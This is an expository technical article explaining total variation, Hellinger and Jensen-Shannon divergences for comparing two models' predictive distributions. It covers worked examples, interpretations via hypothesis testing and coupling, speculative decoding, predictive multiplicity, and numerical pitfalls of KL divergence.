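# Total variation, Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon divergences for comparing the predictions of two models

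## What is being compared, and how are the three measures defined?

Total variation distance, Hellinger distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence measure how far apart two probability distributions are. They apply to machine-learning models because many models output probabilities. A spam filter estimates the probability that a message is spam, an image classifier assigns probabilities to a list of labels, and a language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Comparing two such models on the same input therefore means comparing two lists of non-negative numbers, each adding up to 1. Engineers do this when they retrain, compress or replace a model and want to know how much has changed.

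### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two spam filters, A and B, classify the same 1,000 messages. They favour the same label on every message and are right on 900, so both have 90% accuracy. Filter A always gives its favoured label a probability of 0.99 and the other label 0.01, while filter B gives them 0.60 and 0.40. A mail program that deletes any message with a spam probability above 0.95 would delete every message labelled as spam if it used A, but none if it used B. A is also 99% confident in each of its 100 mistakes.

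A model's *predictive distribution* for an input is the list of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Its *hard prediction* is the answer with the highest probability. The *probe set* is the fixed collection of inputs used to compare two models, here the 1,000 messages. A and B have the same hard prediction on every message but quite different predictive distributions.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing ways of comparing models' outputs largely by how much of the output each one uses. Performance-based measures use the least, because they compare only two scores, such as two accuracies. This is easy to do, but it hides differences in the models' labels as well as in their confidence. If two filters are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 messages, they could make the same 100 mistakes or 200 different ones between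 them, so their labels could conflict on anywhere from 0 to 20% of the messages.

Hard-prediction measures count those conflicts directly. The basic one is the disagreement rate, also known as churn, which the survey describes as particularly popular because it is simple to compute and interpret. Its possible range depends on how accurate the models are, so some researchers rescale it. One version sets the lowest rate that the two accuracies permit to 0 and the highest to 1, so a 10% disagreement between two 90%-accurate filters becomes 0.5. Rescaling doesn't help with A and B, whose disagreement remains zero. Hard predictions can also exaggerate small differences. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, a two-way choice flips even though the probabilities are almost the same.

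Total variation, Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are soft-prediction measures, which compare the models' predictive distributions directly. They need only each model's output probabilities, not correct labels or access to its internals. The survey's remaining families look further into the models by comparing gradients or responses to adversarial inputs, joining layers from the two networks, or comparing internal activations. The two lists of probabilities must refer to the same answers in the same order, which is easy to ensure for two spam filters but takes some care for two language models with different vocabularies.

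### KL divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence is built out of a more basic quantity, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and an answer with p = 0 contributes nothing. For each answer, log(p/q) measures how much more likely that answer is under p than under q, and KL is the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from p. Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.443 bits.

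Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the KL divergence for statistical discrimination, the problem of working out which of two populations some data came from. It is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense (*Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*). The asymmetry can be large: for p = (0.50, 0.50) and q = (0.99, 0.01), KL(p‖q) is 2.33 bits and KL(q‖p) is 0.92 bits. The second answer, which q makes fifty times less likely than p does, has 50% of the weight in the first average but only 1% in the second.

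KL also has no upper limit. If q gives zero probability to an outcome that p allows, KL(p‖q) is infinite, however unlikely that outcome is under p. For example, p = (0.99, 0.01) and q = (1, 0) differ by one percentage point, but KL(p‖q) is infinite, while KL(q‖p) is about 0.0145 bits. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, state more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL. The sum of the two directions, called the J-divergence, is symmetric, but it is infinite whenever either direction is.

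KL is still useful. Klabunde and colleagues note that it is common in knowledge distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The imitated model, called the teacher, is the natural reference, so it makes sense to measure the divergence in one direction. When neither model is a natural reference, a symmetric and finite measure is more convenient.

### The three definitions

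Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

The sum is halved because p and q each add up to 1. If p exceeds q on some answers, q must exceed p by the same total on others, so the full sum counts the discrepancy twice. With this factor, TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, where an event is any set of answers. For example, if p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the event "first or second answer" has probability 0.8 under p and 0.6 under q. No event has a larger difference, so TV is 0.2.

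The squared Hellinger divergence works with square roots:

H²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(pq) = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

The two forms agree because (√p − √q)² expands to p + q − 2√(pq), and the first two terms sum to 2 over all the answers. The sum Σ √(pq) is called the Bhattacharyya coefficient and measures overlap. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no possible answer in common. The Hellinger distance H, the square root of H², is the straight-line distance between the two lists of square roots, divided by √2.

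The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averages the two results:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), in bits

Since m is positive wherever p or q is, neither KL divergence can be infinite. JS also equals the entropy of m minus the average entropy of p and q, which is useful for checking arithmetic. The entropy of p, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out p is. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of JS.

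All three measures are symmetric and run from 0 to 1. TV, H² and JS are *f*-divergences, meaning that each has the form Σ q f(p/q) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0, so applying the same processing to both models' outputs cannot increase them. The graduate textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) lists TV, H and the square root of JS as metrics, so the distance from p to q is never greater than the distance from p to a third distribution plus the distance from there to q. H² and JS do not have this property.

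Klabunde and colleagues call JS averaged over all inputs "a common choice" when the aim is purely to assess similarity. Their survey also includes mean TV, as a special case of two other measures. The first is half the norm of the difference between two outputs, which is TV if the norm is the sum of absolute values. The second, "prediction difference", applies to groups of models and is based on how far each model's output lies from the group average. With the same norm and a group of two, it also reduces to mean TV. Their overview of functional measures has no separate row for Hellinger.

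### One pair, worked by hand

Let one model give a yes-or-no question the distribution p = (0.50, 0.50), and another q = (0.60, 0.40).

For total variation, the differences are 0.10 and 0.10. Half their sum is **0.10**.

For Hellinger, the products are 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 and 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Their square roots are 0.5477 and 0.4472, which add up to 0.9949. So H² is about **0.0051**, and H is about 0.071.

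For Jensen-Shannon, the midpoint is m = (0.55, 0.45). Then

KL(p‖m) = 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.55) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.00725

KL(q‖m) = 0.60 log₂(0.60/0.55) + 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.00735

and the average is about **0.0073 bits**. The entropy route agrees: m has an entropy of 0.99277 bits, p and q have 1 and 0.97095, and 0.99277 minus their average of 0.98548 is 0.0073. The Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.085. For comparison, KL(p‖q) is 0.0294 bits and KL(q‖p) is 0.0290, so here the direction hardly matters.

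The disagreement rate isn't meaningful for this pair. The first model's top probabilities are exactly tied, so whether the hard predictions match depends on how the code breaks ties.

The two spam filters, which predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.40), are much further apart. TV is 0.39, H² is about 0.17 and JS is about 0.21 bits on every message, even though accuracy and label agreement were identical.

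### Other books, other factors of two

The definitions above are one normalisation among several, chosen so that each measure tops out at 1. Textbooks and papers differ by factors of two, often without comment, and a number copied from one into another can be wrong by 100%. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same TV but leave out the halves in the other two, so their H² and JS are each twice the ones above. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, keeps the half in JS and drops it from total variation. In his earlier paper with Verdú he drops it from both, so the same author has two Jensen-Shannon conventions three years apart. The same worked pair gives these values, with JS in bits throughout:

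| Convention | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-1 normalisation | 0.10 | 0.0051 | 0.0073 |
| Polyanskiy and Wu | 0.10 | 0.0101 | 0.0146 |
| Sason | 0.20 | 0.0051 | 0.0073 |
| Sason and Verdú | 0.20 | 0.0051 | 0.0146 |

The name "Hellinger distance" is especially ambiguous. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Hellinger distance* defines it as the square root of 2(1 − Σ√(pq)), which ranges from 0 to √2 and equals 0.101 on the worked pair. The same encyclopedia's entry *Bhattacharyya distance* uses the name for 2(1 − Σ√(pq)), without the square root, which gives 0.0101. The Bhattacharyya distance itself is −ln Σ√(pq), which is infinite when the two distributions do not overlap.

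The Jensen-Shannon value also depends on the unit. The worked value of 0.0073 bits is 0.0051 nats. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a widely used scientific Python library, returns the square root of the divergence, which it computes in nats unless the caller sets another base, so it gives 0.071 for this pair.

Running code on p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) quickly shows which convention it follows. Every measure gives 1 when normalised to the range 0 to 1. A result of 2 means that a factor of 1/2 is missing, and 1.41 indicates a Hellinger distance without the factor of 1/2 under the root. For Jensen-Shannon, 0.69 means the value is in nats, 1.39 means it is in nats without the factor of 1/2, and 0.83 is the square root of the value in nats.

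### Where the measures came from

Ernst Hellinger's 1909 paper dealt with quadratic forms in infinitely many variables, not statistics. According to Vinogradova's *Hellinger integral*, he defined an integral there on an interval [a, b]. To compute its modern, general form, one cuts a space into pieces, squares the value that a function gives to each piece, divides by the size of the piece, adds up the results, and takes the least upper bound over all ways of cutting. Several later authors brought the overlap sum Σ√(pq) into probability and statistics. It is also named after Shizuo Kakutani, who wrote on infinite products of probability measures in 1948, and Kameo Matusita. Anil Bhattacharyya proposed a distance between statistical populations in 1943, but according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* it differs from the one now named after him.

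Imre Csiszár and Tetsuzo Morimoto each published on the general family in 1963, and S. M. Ali and S. D. Silvey did so in 1966. Sason credits all of them with arriving at it independently. Jensen-Shannon divergence in its present form dates from Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy*. Lin's version was more general. It gave one distribution a weight of θ and the other 1 − θ, both in the midpoint and in the average of the two KL terms. Setting θ to ½ gives the measure defined above.

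## What does a given value of each measure mean?

One guessing game gives all three measures a concrete meaning. A fair coin flip determines whether to use model 1, whose predictive distribution is p, or model 2, whose predictive distribution is q. The chosen model samples one answer from its distribution. A player who knows both p and q sees the answer and guesses which model produced it.

Before the answer arrives, each model has a probability of ½. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from model 1:

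r = p/(p + q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to that answer. If p = q, r is ½ and the answer does not help the player identify the model. If only one model could have produced the answer, r is 0 or 1 and the player knows which one did. Because the coin is fair, the answers follow the midpoint distribution m = (p + q)/2, which also appears in the definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

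Each measure is the average, over answers drawn from m, of a score for how far r has moved from ½:

TV = average of |2r − 1|

H² = average of 1 − 2√(r(1 − r))

JS = average of 1 − h(r)

The binary entropy h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability r.

These formulas follow from substituting p = 2mr and q = 2m(1 − r). For TV, ½|p − q| becomes m|2r − 1|. For Hellinger, √(pq) becomes 2m√(r(1 − r)), and since the m's sum to 1, 1 − Σ√(pq) is the sum of m(1 − 2√(r(1 − r))). For Jensen-Shannon, p/m is 2r and q/m is 2(1 − r), so the two KL terms combine into the sum of m[r log₂ 2r + (1 − r) log₂ 2(1 − r)]. The factors of 2 contribute 1 bit, so the bracket equals 1 − h(r).

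Spam filter A gives its favoured label a probability of 0.99, and spam filter B gives the same label 0.60. Suppose each filter draws its label at random from its own probabilities.

| Label | How often it appears (m) | Probability that it came from A (r) | TV score | H² score | JS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 0.795 | 0.623 | 0.245 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Other | 0.205 | 0.024 | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.835 |
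| Average | | | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The averages match the values from the definitions. The favoured label is weak evidence that the prediction came from A, while the other label is almost proof that it came from B.

### Total variation: the best guess and the largest change

The player's best guess is whichever model is more probable given the answer. That guess is right with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, which equals ½ + ½|2r − 1|. Averaged over answers, the success rate is

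(1 + TV)/2

A TV of 0.10 means that the best possible player names the right model 55% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who ignores the answer. For the spam filters, the best player is right 69.5% of the time. Statisticians usually state this in terms of errors. A rule for naming the model has one probability of being wrong when the answer came from model 1 and another when it came from model 2. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that these two probabilities always add up to at least 1 − TV.

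TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of answers. The difference is largest for the set of all answers to which model 1 gives more probability than model 2, because adding any other answer would add a negative or zero difference, and removing one would lose a positive difference. Model 1's excess probability on this set is half of Σ|p − q|, which is TV.

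TV limits how much the probability of any outcome can change when an engineer swaps one model for the other. If TV on a prompt is 0.02, the probability of a refusal, a toxic reply or a wrong answer to that prompt changes by at most two percentage points. If a grader gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, the two models' average marks also differ by at most TV. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that TV is the only *f*-divergence that equals the largest difference in average score over a set of scoring functions. Because the limit is in percentage points, a rare event can still become much more common. With a TV of 0.02, harmful replies could rise from 0.1% to 2.1% of answers, making them 21 times as common.

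### Total variation as a rate of agreement

Two models can answer the same question with linked rather than independent random draws, while each still gives every answer with its own probability, p for one model and q for the other. The probability that both give a particular answer is then at most min(p, q), so they agree with probability at most Σ min(p, q). This sum equals 1 − TV because min(p, q) = ½(p + q − |p − q|).

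A simple procedure reaches this limit. With probability 1 − TV, it draws one answer in proportion to min(p, q) and assigns it to both models. Otherwise, it draws model 1's answer in proportion to its excess, max(0, p − q), and model 2's in proportion to max(0, q − p). Over the two cases combined, model 1's answers follow p exactly and model 2's follow q. Probability theorists call such a linked pair of draws a coupling.

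For p = (0.50, 0.50) and q = (0.60, 0.40), in the best coupling both models answer "yes" 50% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. In the remaining 10%, model 1 answers "no" and model 2 answers "yes". If their answers are drawn independently, the models agree only 50% of the time. Two independent draws from model 1 also agree 50% of the time, so disagreement between sampled answers doesn't show that the models differ.

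Speculative decoding, a method for making language models faster, uses the coupling. A large model normally runs once for every token it generates. In speculative decoding, a small model (the drafter) proposes several tokens, and the large model (the target) checks them all in a single run. Sampling from the target independently and keeping only the tokens that match would waste many proposals. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that this approach can reject tokens even when the drafter and the target are the same model.

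Leviathan, Kalman and Matias found a better rule in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and Chen and colleagues found it independently. Let p be the target's distribution and q the drafter's. The target accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q) and discards the rest of the draft. The chance of acceptance is Σ q·min(1, p/q) = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − TV. This is the coupling above in another form, so the output still follows the target's distribution exactly, and no other rule that preserves this distribution accepts a single drafted token more often.

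A TV value between a drafter and its target is therefore a rejection rate. Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, measured mean acceptance for drafters of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and grouped the token positions by how uncertain the target was:

| Target's entropy (nats) | Share of positions | Acceptance, drafter trained on TV | Acceptance, drafter trained on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 47.6% | 0.877 | 0.819 |
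| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 0.569 |
| 1 to 2 | 13.0% | 0.460 | 0.479 |
| Above 3 | 0.1% | 0.239 | 0.312 |

For the drafter trained on TV, the mean TV runs from about 0.12 where the target's next-token distribution has very low entropy to about 0.76 where it has very high entropy. Ranking the drafters by KL would be misleading here. The drafter trained on KL has the lower KL from the target in every entropy group (for example, 0.46 against 0.79 in the lowest-entropy group), but the target accepts its tokens less often at the low-entropy positions that make up most of the text.

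Training on TV alone doesn't always give the highest acceptance. When Sharma fine-tuned existing drafters for Qwen3-8B, training on TV gave 4.42 tokens per check and training on KL gave 4.14. But for drafters trained from random weights, TV alone gave 4.47, a mixture of 90% TV and 10% KL gave 4.59, and a loss that starts close to KL and gradually turns into TV gave 4.65. KL helps here because a new drafter gives almost no probability to the tokens that the target favours, which makes the gradient of TV nearly vanish but not the gradient of KL.

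Constructing the coupling requires knowing both distributions. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) studies two parties who share random numbers but each know only their own distribution. With weighted MinHash, they agree with probability (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), or 0.82 for the worked pair. With Gumbel sampling, each party adds a shared random number to the log-probability of each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. They then agree at least as often as with weighted MinHash, and when there are only two possible answers, they agree with the full probability of 1 − TV, or 0.90 for the worked pair.

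### Hellinger: how many answers it takes

One answer is often a weak clue, so suppose that the player sees more. The coin picks a model once, and that model answers n times independently. Write pⁿ and qⁿ for the two distributions over the whole list of n answers. The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its answers, so the overlap of pⁿ and qⁿ is

Σ √(p(x₁)⋯p(xₙ) · q(x₁)⋯q(xₙ)) = (Σ √(pq))ⁿ

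The overlap is 1 − H², which gives the product rule:

1 − H²(pⁿ, qⁿ) = (1 − H²(p, q))ⁿ

If each model answers n different questions once, the overlap of the two lists of answers is the product of the n separate overlaps. This requires the answers to be independent, which successive tokens of one reply are not.

The player's success still depends on TV, now between pⁿ and qⁿ, and TV has no product rule. But H² limits TV on both sides. In the 0-to-1 normalisation, the bounds that Polyanskiy and Wu give are

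H² ≤ TV ≤ √(H²(2 − H²))

The worked pair has an overlap of 0.99494 for one answer and 0.99494¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60 for 100 answers. The joint H² for 100 answers is therefore about 0.40, and the joint TV lies between 0.40 and 0.80, so the player is right between 70% and 90% of the time. The exact value is easy to find for this pair because only the number of "yes" answers matters. The best rule is to name model 2 if at least 56 answers are "yes", which gives a joint TV of about 0.69 and a success rate of about 84%.

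When H² is small, 1/H² is roughly the number of independent answers needed to tell the models apart, because (1 − H²)ⁿ is close to e^(−nH²), which stays near 1 until n is comparable to 1/H². For the worked pair, 1/H² is about 197. After 10 answers, the joint TV is at most 0.31 and the player is right at most 66% of the time. After 197 answers, the success rate is between 82% and 97%, and after 1,000 it is above 99%.

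TV does not determine how many answers the player needs to identify the model. Suppose that model 1 never refuses a certain request and model 2 refuses it 10% of the time. TV is 0.10, the same as for the worked pair, but H² is 0.051, ten times larger. A single refusal shows that the answers came from model 2, and the player needs 38 answers to be right 99% of the time, compared with about 530 for the worked pair.

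In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) give conditions under which the Hellinger distance determines, up to a constant factor, how many answers are needed to tell which of two models produced them. If a fair coin picks the model, and both the tolerated error rate δ and H² are at most 1/8, the number needed is ln(1/δ)/H² times a factor that stays within the same constant bounds for every pair of distributions. They trace this result to work from 2002. For an error rate of 1%, ln(1/δ)/H² is 90 answers for the refusal pair and about 910 for the worked pair. Both figures are about twice the number actually needed, so the ratio between them is roughly right.

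The rule breaks down when the player only needs to do slightly better than chance. If the target success rate is (1 + γ)/2 for a small γ, the number of answers needed can be anywhere from about γ²/H² to about γ/H², and Pensia and colleagues show that some pairs lie at each end. For example, lowering the refusal rate in the example from 10% to 1.01% makes H² equal to the worked pair's 0.0051. To be right 55% of the time, the player needs one answer for the worked pair but 11 for the refusal pair, because most of the refusal model's answers give almost no evidence about which model produced them. For a 99% target, the counts are within a factor of two of each other, at about 530 for the worked pair and 386 for the refusal pair.

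For an infinite sequence of different questions, the product rule leads to a theorem of Kakutani, which Polyanskiy and Wu also describe. If the H² values of the questions add up to infinity, the player eventually identifies the model with certainty. If their sum is finite, and no single question can identify the model with certainty, some doubt remains however many answers the player sees. Two models that differ a little on every question can therefore eventually be told apart, provided the differences don't shrink too quickly.

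### Jensen-Shannon: how many bits one answer reveals

Before seeing an answer, the player has 1 bit of uncertainty about which model the fair coin picked. If the answer makes the probability of model 1 equal to r, h(r) bits of uncertainty remain. JS is the average of 1 − h(r), which is the average number of bits that one answer gives about which model produced it. This is usually called the mutual information between the coin and the answer. It cannot exceed 1 bit, because the player starts with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

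For the worked pair, one answer reduces the player's uncertainty about which model produced it by an average of 0.0073 bits, from 1 bit to 0.9927. For the spam filters, the average reduction is 0.21 bits, but it depends heavily on the label. The player still has 0.96 bits of uncertainty after seeing the favoured label, but only 0.17 after seeing the other.

Together, n independent answers give at most n × JS bits of information, and usually less, because later answers partly repeat what earlier ones showed. By Fano's inequality, a player who is right 99% of the time has at most h(0.01) = 0.08 bits of uncertainty left on average, and so must have gained at least 0.92 bits. For the worked pair, that takes at least 0.92/0.0073 ≈ 126 answers. The true number is about 530, roughly four times this lower limit.

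The reading in bits also works when the coin isn't fair. Suppose a company sends 1% of its conversations to a new model and a tester wants to know which model is answering. Always naming the common model is wrong 1% of the time, so a useful test needs a lower error rate. For the pair in which one model never refuses and the other refuses 10% of the time, the tester can reach an overall error of 0.1% with 22 answers if the refusing model is the rare one. The tester names it whenever there is a refusal, and is wrong only if it happens to answer all 22 times without refusing. If the model that never refuses is the rare one, the tester needs 66 answers, because the evidence for that model is an absence of refusals, and it takes a long run without any to outweigh odds of 99 to 1.

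TV, H² and JS are symmetric, so each has the same value in these two situations. The skewed Jensen-Shannon divergence, Lin's general form, differs between them because it weights p and q by the probabilities of the two models. It equals the information that one answer gives about the biased coin, which is 0.0067 bits if the refusing model is the rare one and 0.0015 bits if the other model is.

Let α be the probability of the rarer model. Pensia and colleagues prove that, for a tolerated error between α/100 and α/4, the number of answers needed is α log(1/α) divided by the skewed JS, again up to a constant factor and for H² no greater than 1/8. The numerator is roughly the tester's initial uncertainty, and the denominator is the information per answer. In the example, the formula gives 10 and 44 answers, while the true numbers are 22 and 66.

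A skewed version of Hellinger serves the same purpose. It replaces √(pq) with a product in which the rare model's probability has a larger exponent than the common model's (0.925 and 0.075 when α is 1%). For error targets at or below α², the odds no longer matter and the ordinary ln(1/δ)/H² applies again. For error targets between the two ranges, testing is about as hard as running several easier tests, each with less lopsided odds, and taking a majority vote.

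### More than two models

Klabunde and colleagues note that measures of output behaviour often compare several models at once, and the guessing game extends easily to that case. Pick model i with probability wᵢ, and let m be the weighted average of all the predictive distributions. The information that one answer gives about which model produced it is

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖m)

which is JS when there are two models with equal weights. With k equally likely models the maximum is log₂ k bits, or the logarithm of the number of possible answers if that is smaller.

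The result depends on the weights given to the models, and often there is no natural choice. If 99 of 100 versions of a classifier are nearly identical, equal weights give a small value even if the last version disagrees strongly. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) removes this dependence by using the weights that maximize the information. The maximum, C bits, is the capacity of a channel whose input is the choice of model and whose output is the answer. The paper defines Rashomon Capacity as 2^C.

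They designed it for predictive multiplicity, in which models that perform equally well overall treat individual people differently. A developer can end up with many such models by retraining with different random starting weights. The statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times in this way and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose average loss is below some limit. If one model in the set would grant a loan and another would refuse it, the applicant's result depends on an arbitrary choice made during training.

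Rashomon Capacity is computed separately for each input and runs from 1 to c, the number of classes. It is 1 only if every model in the set gives the same predictive distribution, and c only if, for each class, some model predicts that class with certainty. Adding models to the set never lowers it. Hsu and Calmon compare two sets of models on a yes-or-no question. A set of three models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 has a capacity of about 1.01. A smaller set of two models, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10, has a larger capacity of about 1.37.

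In the set of three, the middle model does not affect the capacity, and the best weights put all the probability on the other two. More generally, Hsu and Calmon prove that, for any input and c classes, at most c models from the Rashomon set account for the whole capacity, even if the set is infinite. This makes the measure practical to estimate. For each class in turn, their algorithm adjusts a trained model's parameters to raise the probability of that class on the input, and stops when the loss goes over the limit. A standard procedure then computes the capacity of the resulting c models.

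They tested this method on data about income, criminal reoffending and high-school maths results, and on a set of small images. It found higher capacities than training 100 models from different random starting weights did. Both methods can miss models, so both underestimate capacity. Many inputs had a capacity above 1 even when the models' test losses were statistically indistinguishable. On the reoffending data, 10 well-chosen models reproduced nearly all of the variation among 163.

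Hard predictions can exaggerate small differences here too. Two models that predict (0.49, 0.51, 0) and (0.51, 0.49, 0) have a Rashomon Capacity very close to 1. Replacing each distribution with its most probable class raises the capacity to 2, which correctly shows a conflict between two of the three classes but hides how slight the disagreement was. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both figures, because the models' probabilities and decisions can conflict to different degrees.

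The capacity can also look small when the disagreement is serious. The models with "yes" probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10 would lead to opposite decisions, yet their capacity is only 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 2. Hsu and Calmon attribute this to the convexity of KL and say that any strictly convex divergence would have the same effect. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) lists a simpler alternative, the viable prediction range, which is the largest difference between the scores that any two models in the set give to the same input. On a yes-or-no question, this equals the largest TV between any two of the models, which is 0.75 here.

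## Why do the three measures stay finite, and what does that gain and cost?

In the guessing game, TV, H² and JS are averages of scores that depend on r, the probability that the answer came from model 1. Each score rises from 0 at r = ½ to 1 when r reaches 0 or 1, so none of the averages can exceed 1. KL(p‖q) averages the score 2r log(r/(1 − r)) over the same answers. This score grows without limit as r approaches 1, so a single answer that model 1 gives and model 2 almost never gives can make KL arbitrarily large.

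### The largest possible value

An *f*-divergence is a sum of terms q f(p/q), which needs a convention for answers that only one model can give. If p = 0, the term is q f(0). If q = 0, the ratio p/q is infinite, and Polyanskiy and Wu set the term to p f′(∞), where f′(∞) is the limit of f(x)/x as x grows. When two predictive distributions have no possible answer in common, there are no other terms. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the divergence equals

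f(0) + f′(∞)

| Measure | f(x) | f(0) | f′(∞) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | half the absolute value of x − 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| H² | ½(1 − √x)² | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| JS (bits) | ½[x log₂ x − (1 + x) log₂((1 + x)/2)] | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| KL(p‖q) | x log x | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| KL(q‖p) | −log x | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |

Adding a multiple of x − 1 to f can change f(0) and f′(∞), but it leaves their sum and the divergence unchanged. For example, writing H² with f(x) = 1 − √x gives 1 and 0 for f(0) and f′(∞) instead of two halves, but the sum is still 1. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) lists the χ² divergence, Σ(p − q)²/q, as another measure that, like KL, has an infinite f′(∞).

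Distributions that partly overlap can't exceed the maximum either. Each answer's two probabilities consist of a shared part, min(p, q), and the excess of one over the other. Because f is convex, the answer's term is at most the term for the shared part, which is zero, plus the term for the excess. The excesses of p over q add up to TV, as do those of q over p, so the divergence is at most TV × (f(0) + f′(∞)). Sason and Verdú give this bound for *f*-divergences in general, so when H² and JS are normalised to run from 0 to 1, neither exceeds TV. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) shows that JS reaches 1 only if the distributions don't overlap.

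### One probe can decide a mean KL

Suppose a reference model assigns the two answers to a yes-or-no question probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and a candidate assigns them (10⁻¹², 1 − 10⁻¹²). The first answer contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/10⁻¹²) ≈ 13.5 nats to the KL from the reference to the candidate, and the second subtracts 0.35, leaving 13.1. If the other 999 of 1,000 probes have a KL of 0.005 nats each, the mean is 0.018 nats, and this one question accounts for 72% of it. On the same question, TV is 0.50, H² is 0.29 and JS is 0.31 bits. No single probe out of 1,000 can move the mean of any of these three measures by more than 0.001.

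Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, has the same problem because it averages −log q over the tokens that actually come next. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) found that a heavy tail of high-loss tokens can dominate this average, and suggests also looking at the median and 95th percentile of the loss.

A heavy tail doesn't always spoil the comparison, though. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (*Displacement Is Not Direction*, 2026) measured the KL from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 28 quantised versions of it, which store the model's weights at lower precision. The versions' average benchmark score had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the mean KL, −0.69 with the median and −0.75 with the 99th percentile. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, however, none of the three ranked quality reliably. Compressed copies of one model probably seldom rule out an answer that the original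 favours, but models with different training data may do so more often.

### Clipping makes the result depend on a constant

If q is zero where p is not, KL is infinite and so is its mean over the probe set. In theory, a language model never gives a token zero probability, because the softmax function makes every probability positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ rounds to zero. Code that computes log-probabilities directly, without exponentiating first, avoids this rounding.

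The common fix is to replace very small values of q with a constant, ε. There is no standard choice. The KL loss in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, clips both inputs at 10⁻⁷ by default. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the preferences that language models state with those their choices reveal, adds 0.001 to the denominator. Nikolić and colleagues use a log-probability of −10, or about 0.000045, in one variant of their measurement. With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0, 1), replacing q by (ε, 1 − ε) gives:

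| ε | KL(p‖q), nats | JS, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.76 | 0.306 |
| 0.000045 | 4.31 | 0.311 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7.37 | 0.311 |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.12 | 0.311 |

Each further factor of ten adds 1.15 nats to the KL, while JS has already settled at its exact value.

The constant ε can also change which of two models looks closer to a reference. Suppose the reference predicts (0.9, 0.1), model X predicts (1, 0) and model Y predicts (0.45, 0.55). With ε = 10⁻³, the KL from the reference is 0.37 nats for X and 0.45 for Y, so X is closer. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the value for X rises to 1.29 and Y is closer, even though Y's most likely answer differs from the reference's. TV and JS need no constant. TV is 0.10 for X and 0.45 for Y, and JS is 0.05 bits for X and 0.18 bits for Y, so X is closer by both measures.

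Smoothing changes TV only slightly. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) proves that mixing the same uniform distribution into both distributions, with weight ε, multiplies their TV by exactly 1 − ε. But the KL terms grow as ε shrinks if one distribution gives zero probability to an answer and the other doesn't.

### Truncated token lists

Zeros are unavoidable when only part of the predictive distribution is available. Many language-model services return the probabilities of only the 20 most likely next tokens, and storing full distributions takes a lot of space. Nikolić and colleagues calculate that one full distribution over Qwen3.6's 248,320 tokens takes about 485 kilobytes, while a list of the top 60 takes 480 bytes.

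KL can be infinite even between a model's prediction and a truncated copy of it. If p is the full distribution and p̂ keeps only its top *k* tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, KL(p‖p̂) is infinite unless the dropped tokens had zero probability, as *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) points out. The reverse, KL(p̂‖p), is finite. If the kept tokens hold 99% of the probability, it is −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats, and TV is 0.01.

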